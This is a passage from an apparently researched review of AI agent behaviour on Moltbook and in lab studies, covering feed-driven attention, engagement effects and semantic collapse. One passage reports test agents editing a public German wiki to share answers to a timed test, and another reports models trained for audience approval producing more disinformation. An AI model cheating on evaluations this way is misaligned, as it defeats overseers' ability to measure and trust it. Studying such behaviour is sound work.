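Larger discussions contain some exchange. Among those with 25 to 99 comments, De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% were completely flat. The longest chain was typically three comments deep and rarely more than seven, whereas Reddit discussions often reach ten levels or more once a conversation develops. Depth grew as n^0.1 and width as n^1.1, where n is the number of comments and width is the largest number of comments at any one level. A discussion with ten times as many comments is therefore about 13 times as wide but only 1.3 times as deep.

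Zerhoudi and colleagues also tested whether replies engage with what they answer. They used a classifier trained on debates and social media conversations to sort the relation between each message and the one before it:

- no argumentative relation, 64.55%
- support, 34.18%
- rephrasing, 1.26%
- disagreement, 0.01%

The paper treats the first group as comments unrelated to the post. That goes too far, because a comment like "Welcome, glad you joined" argues nothing but still suits an introduction. It is also unclear how unusual 64.55% is without the same classifier's results for Reddit.

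Ayan tested whether comments relate to their posts by comparing embeddings of 50,000 posts paired with their comments and 50,000 random pairs. The average cosine similarity was 0.182 for real pairs and 0.117 for random ones, so agents' comments are slightly closer in topic to their posts than chance would produce. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead measured shared vocabulary, reporting 3.2% in one passage of their paper and 0.69% in another. This measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in both texts combined, so a short comment on a long post scores low whatever it is about. A comment of 20 distinct words, all taken from a post with 100 distinct words, would score only 20%.

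The near absence of disagreement is a more striking result. If disagreement were actually about as common as in an ordinary human forum, the classifier would have to be missing nearly all of it.

### How reading a ranked feed can produce this pattern

An agent does not need any preference for famous authors, or any dislike of conversation, to behave this way. A simple routine is enough:

1. A scheduler starts the agent. On Moltbook, the recommended interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.
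2. The agent requests a feed, and the posts near the top enter the model's input.
3. The model writes a comment on one of them, and the program publishes it.
4. The visit ends. Unless the program saves the author's name or the discussion, the agent has no record of either.
5. The next visit starts with a new feed, whose top posts are mostly by other authors.

Step 2 concentrates attention on the posts the feed shows first. Step 3 produces comments directly under posts. Steps 4 and 5 make two agents unlikely to meet again. Attention to a post fades as newer posts push it out of view.

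Suppose agents A, B, C and D each publish one equally good post, and the feed sorts by upvotes. An early vote puts A's post first, followed by B's, C's and D's. Each visitor then comments on one post and upvotes it, with a 60% chance of choosing the first post, 25% the second, 10% the third and 5% the fourth. After 1,000 visitors, the posts have about 600, 250, 100 and 50 comments. A's lead keeps its post on top, which brings it more votes. If the feed order were random, each post would get 250 comments on average.

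The four authors wrote one post each, so the Gini coefficient for their posting is 0. The coefficient for comments received is 0.45, or 0.998 if the 1,000 visitors are included as having received zero comments.

If the authors also comment on each other's posts, with B, C and D commenting on A's and A commenting on B's, the network has 1,004 links. Only the two between A and B are mutual, so reciprocity is 0.2%. There are no triangles and every discussion is flat. If the authors then answered every comment under their own posts, reciprocity would approach 100% by Holtz's definition but remain 0.2% by Price and colleagues' definition.

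Price and colleagues found a pattern that fits this kind of feedback. They divided agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The earliest group averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent (median 21), and the latest averaged 1.9 (median 1). But early agents had more days to collect votes and fewer competitors, and their owners may have been more skilled. The inflated vote counts also affect the averages.

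The best evidence for feed reading comes from outside Moltbook. In June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered they could edit a small German wiki and used it to share answers to a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and kept no memory afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reconstructs the wiki's list of recent edits each time an agent chose a page. When an agent added to an existing page that was new to it, that page appeared among the last 100 edits 89% of the time. An agent had roughly a one-in-five chance of choosing a page that accounted for a fifth of those edits.

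Visibility affected which pages agents chose to edit much more than past popularity did. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier writers, those with ten lines in the list of recent edits were about eight times as likely to be chosen as those with one. Among pages with similar visibility, the chance rose by a factor of 2.3 once a page had a few writers, then stayed flat even at 50 writers. A model in which agents create a new page 26% of the time and otherwise pick a random line from the last 100 edits came close to the real distribution of writers per page. It predicted that 2.8% of pages would attract at least 20 writers, compared with an actual 3.1%. Each edit returned a page to the top of the list, which was enough to make some pages far more popular than others.

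Nobody logged what those agents read, so the study shows only that the visible list predicts their choices. The wiki also had no votes, and its agents shared a task. On Moltbook, agents can sort the feed in several ways, not all of which seem to use votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a median wait of 55 seconds for a post's first comment. A post that young has hardly any votes, so many first commenters probably found it in a list of new posts. Ayan reports a median of 18.5 minutes, but the archive behind that figure lacks about a fifth of all comments and may often miss the first one.

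### Spam, short lives and changing instructions

Much of what agents publish on Moltbook is not meant for readers. Ayan found that 62.8% of posts in the first two months were commands to create or register cryptocurrency tokens. A typical one was a line of code claiming 100 units of a token, which a separate website recorded. Only 8.2% of these posts received a comment, and excluding them raises the share of posts with comments from 28% to 61.3%. Reciprocity was still only 2.69% among the remaining posts, so the token trade explains much of the lack of comments on Moltbook but little of the low reciprocity.

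Comment spam instead concentrates comments on a small share of posts. De Marzo and colleagues identified 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded, which made up 0.8% of posts but held about half of the stored comments. They removed these posts before measuring the decay of attention and the shape of discussions, so those results are more reliable than totals from unfiltered archives.

Many agents are active only briefly, which is a serious alternative to the feed explanation. Nearly half of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data (46.3%) posted or commented exactly once. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped at least two days before the 40-day archive ended. An agent cannot reply after its owner switches it off, however good its memory is. Comparing only pairs of agents that both stayed active for weeks would help to separate the two explanations.

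Before March, Moltbook's recurring checklist for agents had no step for checking replies to their own posts. A redesign around 1 March made answering those replies the top priority and told agents not to post merely because time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48%, but the share of discussions in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. That share should have risen if the missing step had been the main reason authors were absent, though Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, which may have been too few. Ayan's weekly reciprocity stayed near 2.7% until late March, but it does not count authors' answers under their own posts, so it could not have shown an increase in them.

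Other before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret. When the interval between visits fell to 30 minutes in early February, the share of posts with comments dropped from 90.1% to 32.0%. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to agents posting more than others could comment on. But the token trade grew rapidly in the same week, accounting for 96% of new posts on 9 February, and that alone could explain most of the drop.

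Early data can also mislead. In Holtz's data from the first three and a half days, 94.6% of posts received comments, but that level did not last. Comments per post also followed a clean power law only during the launch, while the decay of attention and the weak growth of upvotes persisted for months. Di Ciocco and colleagues account for the platforms' different ages by comparing Moltbook with early Reddit, but Reddit was growing in 2008 and Moltbook was losing agents. On Moltbook, 23% of active accounts both posted and commented, against 20% on Reddit, so a shortage of such accounts does not explain the contrast between the platforms.

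A post's position in the feed also explains only part of the attention it gets. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) covers 15 days in April and May, when a tenth of the 3,479 authors wrote 78.1% of the posts. Posts about outside events such as court rulings, security breaches and new AI models received 27% to 60% more comments than other posts, after adjustment for length, time of day and the author's output and prominence. A post's topic therefore seems to affect agents' choices, at least among the posts they see.

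## Whether engagement changes what agents write

Votes on Moltbook have had little or no detectable effect on what an individual agent writes next. Engagement could still change what the platform as a whole contains, and it changes a model directly if a developer trains on it. There are three routes:

- Adaptation happens within one agent. The agent has to see how its posts scored and save something about it for later visits.
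- Sorting happens when similar agents gather in the same community or stay there longer. No agent has to change how it writes.
- Selection happens when people act on the scores. Owners can copy a successful style into their agents' instructions, and developers can train a model on the posts that an audience preferred.

Some sorting is probably happening on Moltbook now, although votes seem to play a small part in it. Owners can also copy successful posts, but nobody has measured how often they do. Training requires a developer to collect and use engagement data.

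### Votes and an agent's next posts

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents adapted during Moltbook's first weeks. The data included roughly 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments from nearly 39,000 authors, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*.

They divided each agent's posts into consecutive batches of, for example, ten. In each batch they picked out the top 30% and the bottom 30% by score (upvotes minus downvotes) and averaged the embeddings of each group. Then they checked whether the agent's next batch had moved toward the high scorers and away from the low scorers:

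net progress = (increase in distance from low scorers) − (increase in distance from high scorers)

Suppose a batch has a cosine distance of 0.20 from both groups. If the next batch is 0.25 from the low scorers and 0.15 from the high scorers, net progress is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. The subtraction matters because a new batch contains neither group, so it will usually be further from both.

Net progress centred on zero, and its distribution barely changed when the researchers shuffled the scores within each batch to remove any link between a post's content and its score. They got the same result when they compared word sequences instead of embeddings, so agents did not repeat the phrasing of their successful posts either.

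Commenting on someone else's post had no visible effect on what an agent wrote afterwards. The team compared windows of about 20 posts from before and after the comment, and the later posts were no closer to the one the agent had commented on. The result was much the same for random posts from the same day.

These tests mostly cover prolific agents, because the vote test needs around 20 posts from an agent and the comment test around 40, while the average author in the data wrote about seven. Some prolific accounts run simple scripts that could not respond to votes. Scores were also sparse. In the larger archive of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, and if most posts in a batch score zero, the top and bottom groups are partly arbitrary. The tests could therefore have missed a weak effect.

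One reason to expect agents to adapt little to engagement is that they may not remember it. Li, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*, note that memory files are optional in OpenClaw and typically do not hold an agent's full browsing history. An agent that never looks up its old scores cannot learn from them. People may not respond strongly to small rewards either. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users symbolic awards and concluded that these users may be fairly resilient to such simple attempts to influence them.

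Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *MoltNet*, using a month of data on 148,000 agents. Among agents with the most karma, about 60% of posts came after the agent's most upvoted post, which they interpret as a response to reward. The share was about 35% for agents with middling karma. If an agent's top post is equally likely to be any of its n posts, the expected share is (n − 1)/(2n), or 33% for three posts and 45% for ten, so 35% doesn't indicate extra posting. The 60% is above chance, but upvotes were most plentiful around the launch, so an early agent's top post would tend to be one of its first even if the agent ignored votes.

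Feng and colleagues also compared posts with the agents' profile descriptions. For 71% of 9,214 agents, posts after the top post were less similar to the description than posts before it, and average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity also declined over agents' first week in general, and the team reports no comparison that divides each agent's posts at a randomly chosen post instead. The token trade, which grew rapidly after the launch, could also explain the drop, because an agent that began issuing token commands would match its description less well regardless of its votes. The shuffled-score test, which is better evidence, showed no adaptation.

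### Communities shaped by who posts in them

Moltbook's communities have nevertheless become more distinct from each other. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied 377,018 posts in 42 submolts over a period they give as both 100 days and 18 weeks. The average difference in word frequencies between pairs of submolts rose from 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 means no difference.

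Posts became significantly more similar to each other within 12 of the 42 communities and significantly less similar within eight. Small, specialised communities converged faster, while large general ones such as m/introductions tended to diverge.

If agents were adapting to their communities, long-standing members should have converged the most. They did not. The team repeated the analysis with only those agents that were active in at least ten of the weeks, and none of the converging communities showed significant convergence among them. Most of the change therefore seems to come from turnover in who was posting. The paper describes two ways this could work:

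- Newcomers fit in from the start. The average similarity between a newcomer's first post and its chosen community was 0.47, against 0.34 for a random other community.
- Agents that fit in stay longer. Those with above-median similarity to their community were active for 3.69 weeks on average, against 3.40 for the rest, and posted 8.1 times a week against 6.8.

Another plausible explanation for the newcomer result is that agents adapt to a community only for the post they are writing. An agent posting in m/cybersecurity will probably write about security whatever its usual subject, because the model's input includes the community's name and perhaps some recent posts. Li, Han and colleagues found that profile descriptions explain only 5.6% of the variation in newcomers' similarity, and that the effect persists among agents with generic descriptions. One would also expect both findings if agents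 write to suit the forum. A better test would compare an agent's earlier posts elsewhere with the community it later joined.

Other evidence suggests that agents lack strong, settled tastes. Profile descriptions did not help Li, Han and Zhang predict which new submolts agents would join. Simple rules based on a submolt's popularity, or on which submolts tend to share members, predicted this better than methods that learned a profile of each agent.

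Votes seem to contribute little to any sorting. Posts closer to their community's average did score higher, and the link disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores. They call similarity the strongest correlate of score, with a coefficient of 0.28 on log(1 + score) for a full unit of cosine similarity. But the gap in similarity between a newcomer's own community and a random one is 0.13, so the predicted advantage is only about 4% in 1 + score (e^(0.28 × 0.13) ≈ 1.04).

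The difference in how long agents stayed is about two days, and the study does not show that low scores made agents leave. Part of the difference in posting rates may be an artefact. The community average excludes the post being tested but includes its author's other posts, so prolific agents pull the average toward their own posts.

The 42 communities also hold only 12% of the posts in the archive, and they exclude m/general, where most agents posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 863 communities and found that 92.5% covered nearly every topic in similar proportions, so the best evidence of sorting comes from a specialised minority of communities.

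### How a style can spread when no agent learns

Owners can read Moltbook, see which kinds of posts do well and rewrite their agents' instructions to match. Posts of that kind can then become more common even if every agent ignores its own votes.

Let p be the share of agents that write type A posts, while the others write type B. In each round, owners rewrite or replace a fraction c of all agents. They copy the type of a post they have seen, choosing posts in proportion to their scores. If type A posts score s times as much as type B posts on average, then

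new p = (1 − c) × p + c × s × p / (s × p + 1 − p)

The first term covers the agents that owners leave alone, and the second covers the copies. Subtracting p gives the change per round:

change in p = c × (s − 1) × p × (1 − p) / (1 + (s − 1) × p)

The share of type A grows when s > 1 and some agents copy (c > 0). It stays the same if s = 1 or c = 0.

*How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports that philosophical posts on Moltbook received 1.58 times as many upvotes as others, after adjusting for the number of comments, which gives a realistic value for s. Suppose 10% of agents write philosophical posts and owners rewrite a tenth of all agents each round. The copies are then 0.158 / 1.058 = 14.9% philosophical, and the overall share rises from 10% to 10.5%. The share reaches half after about 44 rounds, or after five if every owner copies in every round. If owners rewrite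 a tenth of agents each round but the advantage is only 4%, as in the estimate for similarity above, reaching half takes more than 500 rounds.

Both s and c may be small. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between upvotes and a post's length (0.063) or whether it contained a link (0.018), so owners seeking upvotes have little reason to copy those features. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed owners who revise their agents, but some did so to avoid repetition, which works against copying.

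The token trade accounted for most new posts within two weeks of the launch, which suggests that copying can be very fast when the reward is worth more than votes.

### Models trained to win an audience

An owner's edit changes one agent, but a developer who trains on audience response changes every agent later built on that model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The social media version worked as follows:

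1. The model reads a news article and writes two posts about it.
2. Twenty simulated users compare the posts, give their thoughts and pick one. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, plays each user from a short biography.
3. The researchers keep the post that most users preferred and train the model to make it more likely.
4. In a variant called text feedback, they also train the model to predict the users' thoughts.

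They used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each test post contained disinformation.

| Model | Training | Wins against untrained version | Posts with disinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Preferred posts | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Preferred posts and text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% |
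| Llama | Preferred posts | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Preferred posts and text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% |

The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

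Llama became more popular while producing less disinformation, so popularity and disinformation do not have to rise together. But across the three tasks, El and Zou used five measures of harmful content for each of two models, and the other nine of the ten results got worse. Most of the changes were small. For example, misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60% with text feedback.

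The results also depend on the simulated audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with users defined by attributes such as age and income instead of biographies, Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 2.70% to 4.79% with text feedback but fell to 2.38% without it. The untrained model's rate was 1.66% in the first set of experiments and 2.70% in the second, although it had not been trained on either audience's choices. Rates this low apparently vary by about a percentage point for other reasons, so the 188.6% increase is a very uncertain estimate. The paper also reports no comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen posts, which would separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of the extra training.

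El and Zou had real people judge only the sales pitches. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in simulation. This result is decent evidence that the gain in persuasion carries over to people, but it does not cover disinformation in posts. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may penalise made-up claims. They add that a simulated audience is more realistic when the buyers are agents, and the same could be true of a forum of agents.

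Votes on a forum do not train a model unless someone chooses to use them for training. Meta, which has owned Moltbook since March 2026, could in principle use Moltbook's votes this way.

### Changing how the platform shows posts

The score advantage s depends partly on which posts the platform shows readers. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) varied this selection in a simulation of 500 users. GPT-4o-mini played each user, with a persona based on a survey of American voters. Over 10,000 steps, users could write about a news headline, repost or follow someone. The model and the personas stayed fixed, so any pattern had to come from what users saw and shared and whom they followed.

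The simulation reproduced three familiar problems of social media. About 92% of follow links stayed within the same political group. The top tenth of users held 75% to 80% of all followers. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic version included a simple one. Each timeline had five posts from accounts the user followed and five from other accounts. Among the posts from other accounts, those with more reposts were more likely to appear.

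The chronological version is a better test of the claim because it filled those places with the newest posts. The Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and the most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Political clustering did not decrease, and the link between partisanship and reach became stronger. In this simulation, engagement ranking explains much of the inequality but not the clustering or the advantage of partisan users.

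They tried five other designs:

- Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality, but by less than the chronological feed did.
- Boosting posts from the other side changed little, because users still engaged mostly with their own.
- Favouring posts that software rated as empathetic or well reasoned weakened the partisan advantage and lowered the within-group share of links to about 87%. It also concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.
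- Hiding follower and repost counts led users to follow and repost somewhat more, with little effect on the three problems.
- Hiding biographies also had little effect.

These simulated users imitate American voters, so the results are only indirect evidence about agents on Moltbook. In a larger simulation, *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) also found that placement matters. Its 13,835 agents reacted to real posts from X, and moving verified news up the feed increased engagement with it more than adding news or celebrity endorsements did. The researchers compared only the effect of adding news with results from a study of people, and the two results broadly agreed.

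## Why interacting agents' output becomes less varied without retraining

The range of meanings that agents express can narrow as they keep generating text, even when nobody votes on their output, edits an instruction or trains a model. Researchers call this semantic collapse. It differs from model collapse, which involves training new models on earlier models' output. The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the idea. Language models start with a much narrower range than people do, and that range shrinks somewhat further as the models read their own and each other's text.

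### Three agents with nothing to discuss

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, put three copies of a model into a conversation without a topic, a task or a reward. The prompt told each copy, "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules." Each round worked as follows:

1. The agents speak in random order, using up to 200 tokens each (about 150 English words).
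2. A separate model decides whether a message addresses the other agents. If it does, they each react.
3. The program saves the messages. It adds the latest rounds and some older passages to each agent's next input.

Nothing from outside enters the conversation. The team ran three 1,000-round conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V3. Shorter experiments brought the total to ten models.

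They embedded each block of ten rounds and measured its cosine distance from the first block. The distance rose early, then levelled off, averaging 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. The conversations stayed fairly close to where they started, but they did not necessarily narrow, because a conversation can stay at that distance from its opening and still cover as many subjects as before.

Two other measures do show narrowing. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct meanings a sample contains, so ten identical texts score 1 and ten unrelated ones score 10. For samples of ten 16-token fragments, it fell 3%, from 7.16 in the first third of the conversations to 6.96 in the last third. The other measure, which uses no embeddings, sorts words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how many topics each block covers. That number fell 31%, from 2.38 in the first 100 rounds to 1.65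 in the last 100. The topic count is probably more informative, because 16 tokens may be too few to show what a conversation is about.

Meanwhile, the agents' vocabulary kept growing, but mostly because any text adds new words as it gets longer. After 500 rounds the agents had used 3,572 distinct words on average, and drawing words at random with the same overall frequencies would have produced 3,382. Kong and colleagues nonetheless emphasise the contrast between the new words and the old meanings.

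Each model seems to narrow toward its own subjects and phrasing. In the last 200 rounds, a classifier correctly identified which of the five models had written a round 99% of the time.

### The same test with a topic

One objection is that this setup is unrealistic, because developers train these models to help with requests and here there were none. Text from Microsoft's Phi-4 fell into two groups, one with many words such as "clarify" and "guidance" and the other with many such as "feedback" and "implement". This vocabulary looks much like that of an assistant that has not yet been given a task.

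Kong and colleagues therefore also gave agents from four model families six questions from Reddit's r/AskReddit. They compared 20,000 tokens of each conversation with 20,000 tokens of human replies to the same question.

| Measure | People on Reddit | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance from the first 200 tokens | 0.507 | 0.367 |
| Distinct meanings in 20 chunks of text (Vendi score) | 11.2 | 5.0 |
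| Change in that score from early to late | +0.5 | −0.3 |

The gap in Vendi score between people and models is about 20 times as large as the decline in the models' score. Nearly all of that gap was present early in the conversations, so it mostly reflects how the models already wrote, not the effect of their interaction.

Part of the gap is also because Reddit threads have many more than three participants. Adjusting for this reduces the gap in Vendi score from 6.3 to 4.5 and the gap in distance from 0.140 to 0.126. The sample is small, but people's replies ranged further from their starting point on all six questions.

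### Thirteen attempts to restore variety

The team tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly in conversations of 200 rounds with three runs per model. They fall into three groups:

- **How the model chooses words.** The team varied the temperature (the amount of randomness in each choice) and the length limit, and tried a method that penalises words leading back to recent content.
- **What the model reads.** They rewrote the prompt in several ways, removed the long-term memory, selected more varied memories, and inserted unrelated passages every 30 rounds.
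- **The agents and the program around them.** They mixed three different models, changed the number of agents, switched to other agent software, used models with weaker safety training, reduced the models' tendency to agree, and trained a model to move away from earlier meanings.

None of these reliably produced conversations that were both broader and coherent. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36, but the average distance between its output and the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The output had become strings of word fragments in several languages, which an embedding model presumably places close to one another.

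Training for diversity failed in a similar way. It was the only intervention that significantly increased the distance between separate runs, but the runs differed because each repeated its own nonsense. One run filled its messages with variations on "next step" in English and Chinese.

These results are weaker evidence against some of the milder interventions, because with only three runs per condition, the tests could easily miss a moderate effect. One such intervention was a prompt for agents to treat their memory as a list of subjects to avoid. It increased the distance from the opening in all four models, by 0.019 to 0.089. No increase was statistically significant on its own, but the largest, if real, would put GPT-4-mini roughly three-quarters above its usual level. The prompt did not make separate runs more different from each other.

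The test of outside material was also limited, because the team ran it only on GPT-4-mini and the program did not save the inserted passages to memory. The conversation moved away briefly and then returned. An agent that looks things up every day and keeps notes on them would get a much larger and more lasting supply of new material.

### How output becomes the next input

One model talking to itself showed the same early movement and levelling off as three agents did. The effect therefore does not require agents to persuade or imitate each other. Kong and colleagues propose that it comes from the way language models generate text:

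1. A model writes about something that its training and its current input make likely.
2. The program adds this text to the next input.
3. The model tends to continue patterns in its input. Components called induction heads find earlier places where the current word occurred and make whatever followed it there more likely to come next.
4. Common subjects and phrases therefore become more common in the input, and rare ones drop out.

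A small bias in the third step is enough. Suppose that 60% of the recent messages concern subject A and 40% concern subject B, so the odds of A are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the model picked subjects exactly in proportion to its input, the split would drift at random, with no average tendency toward A. Suppose instead that the model slightly favours the more common subject, so that

new odds = (old odds)^1.2

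and that each round's messages replace the previous ones. The share of A rises to 62% after one round, 73% after five and 92% after ten.

The direct evidence comes from replaying transcripts through Llama-3-8B, a small open model. In 61% of the 759 cases where a word had appeared before, the model's top prediction was the continuation that had usually followed it. This confirms that the copying happens, but the team did not switch off the induction heads to see whether the conversation stayed more varied. Later text was also easier to compress when the compression program had already processed earlier text from the same run rather than from another run. This advantage grew over time, which fits the proposed feedback.

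A third piece of evidence is less convincing. After 200 rounds, 92% of the most common early words were still in use, compared with 17% of the rarest. But rare words often fail to reappear in any text. A word that averages one appearance per 100 rounds has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the final ten, so much of this difference would exist even if the vocabulary had not narrowed.

Two other explanations found little support. Reducing Llama's tendency to agree by 58% on a standard test left the narrowing unchanged, and so did using two models that hobbyists had altered to refuse less. The second result does not rule out training as a cause, because those models had still gone through most of the usual process. Lai and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that training on human preferences substantially reduced the variety of a model's answers. Such training could explain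 why models start out narrow, and feedback from their own text could then narrow them further.

### Agents on Moltbook over several weeks

Moltbook is a better test of what happens outside the laboratory, because its agents run on various models and their owners can give them new material. Lai and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study of closed conversations, collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents from 27 January to 15 June 2026. They analysed the 30,076 agents that ran on a regular schedule and had written at least ten posts or comments.

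Their main measure is the average cosine distance between all pairs of texts that an agent published in a week. Comparing every pair would be slow, so they used a shortcut. Scale each text's vector to length 1, average the n vectors, and let R be the length of the average. Then

diversity = 1 − (nR² − 1) / (n − 1)

R is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and it shrinks as they spread out. For example, three texts, two identical and one unrelated, could have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (2/3, 1/3), so R² = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. The diversity is 1 − (3 × 5/9 − 1) / 2 = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The average distance between pairs is also 2/3, because the three distances are 0, 1 and 1. In practice, two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart instead of 1.

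Among accounts followed for eight weeks, average diversity was 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users. Every weekly score for an agent was below the median for people. Agents' diversity fell by 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' diversity did not fall. The decline was 0.010 a week when the researchers compared older and newer agents within the same calendar week, so a general change in the platform does not explain it.

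At 0.013 a week, a gap of 0.30 would take 23 weeks to develop. Most of it must therefore have existed when the agents began posting, as in the closed conversations. Of the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65% became less varied, but only 13% did so by a statistically significant amount.

There is less evidence that agents are becoming more like each other. The researchers measured how far each text was from the five closest texts by other agents that week. The average distance was 0.32 for agents and 0.50 for people on the equivalent measure. The agents' distance fell by only 0.0024 a week, and the comparison within calendar weeks was consistent with no change. Only 45% of agents moved closer to their peers.

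### Whether embeddings measure style

Embeddings reflect genre, length and characteristic phrasing as well as meaning, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. A Reddit user might write one-line jokes in one community and long advice in another, while an agent writes neat paragraphs everywhere. This difference in style could explain some of the gap between 0.49 and 0.79.

Kong and colleagues checked their embedding distances by having two other language models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of transcript blocks without seeing the distances. Rated similarity fell as distance grew, with correlations of −0.86 and −0.72. This is good support for using the distances to compare the agents' conversations with each other, but the check did not test comparisons with people because the pairs included no human text.

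In a separate comparison with 2,000 Reddit threads, adjusting for message length shrank the gap between people and models from 0.327 to between 0.209 and 0.250, so length accounted for roughly a quarter to a third of it. The Moltbook gap may be inflated by a similar amount, but nobody has adjusted it for length. Length is less likely to explain the weekly decline, which was measured within each agent, although an owner may have switched an agent to a different model or task in the meantime.

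### What owners of varied agents do

Some agents on Moltbook remain much more varied than the rest. Lai and colleagues found that 3,818 agents (12.7%) ranked in the top fifth both for their own diversity and for their distance from other agents. Of the 365 such agents with at least four weeks of data, 294 had no significant decline in rank on either measure. However, an agent can keep its rank while narrowing at the same rate as everyone else.

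The researchers interviewed 11 owners. Those with more varied agents tended to value originality for its own sake and to supply broad or unusual material. One discussed books with his agent instead of giving it a narrow task, and said "I gave my agent a library card". Another broadened the subject from food affordability to finance when the agent grew repetitive. A third, whose material included theology and slug biology, advised other owners to "feed it something that is not about AI". By contrast, an owner whose agent ranked at the 25th percentile for diversity said he did not much care what it wrote as long as it earned karma and wasn't flagged as spam.

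A survey of 53 owners is consistent with this. Among owners of agents with above-median diversity, 24 of 35 named originality as one of their main criteria, compared with 7 of 18 among the others. Nearly all owners in both groups had changed their agent's setup. In their latest revision, 13 of 33 owners of more varied agents had changed the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 1 of 17 in the other group. Owners in the other group more often edited the agent's stored memory.

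These groups are small, and the survey covered only agents that were already distinctive among their peers. All 11 interviewees were men, mostly with technical jobs. Owners may also have written some of the posts, and Moltbook does not record which ones. The findings are useful as ideas to test, for example by giving randomly chosen agents new reading material each week.

Agents with varied output may also make their neighbours' output more varied. In weeks when a community had a larger share of these agents, the other agents there wrote more varied text too. The difference was only about 1.2% across the typical range of shares, and an outside event that gave everyone more to write about could produce the same pattern.

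### Networks that mix people and agents

Controlled experiments can show more directly what people add. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged participants in five-by-five grids. In each of 25 iterations, every participant chose a story, changed it and passed it on. Some grids contained only people, some only OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some both. The study included 879 people.

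The AI-only networks had the most diverse stories at first but became less diverse. The mixed networks became more diverse and finished highest. The human-only networks were the least diverse on average, contrary to what the comparisons with Reddit would suggest. One reason is that people kept more of the stories they received, while GPT-4o kept little. Another may be that the measure was based on shared words, and the closed conversations showed that a model can vary its words much more than its meanings.

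A later experiment, which measured diversity by distances in meaning, found the opposite order. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision. Stories from all-AI chains were less diverse than those from all-human chains, although readers rated the AI stories more creative. When a person did the planning, the stories became more diverse and remained so after the later AI stages, with no loss of creativity. When a person did the revising, diversity also rose, but creativity ratings fell.

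Part of the advantage of a mixed group is simple arithmetic. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for a population in which a fraction x uses an AI agent:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

Suppose the average distance between two texts is 0.8 when both are by people working alone, 0.4 when both are written with the agent, and 0.9 when there is one of each. Diversity, the average distance across all pairs, is then 0.80 with no agent users, 0.81 when they are a quarter of the population, 0.75 at half and 0.49 at nine-tenths. A few texts of a different kind can therefore add variety even if they closely resemble each other. This could help explain the mixed networks' high diversity, but not why it rose over time.

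### When narrow output suits the task

Low diversity is not always a fault. An agent that reports security flaws every day should keep writing about them, and one interviewed owner said he valued consistency in agents. Some of the decline on Moltbook could come from agents specialising. But if that explained all of it, we would expect the agents to become less similar to each other, and on average they did not.

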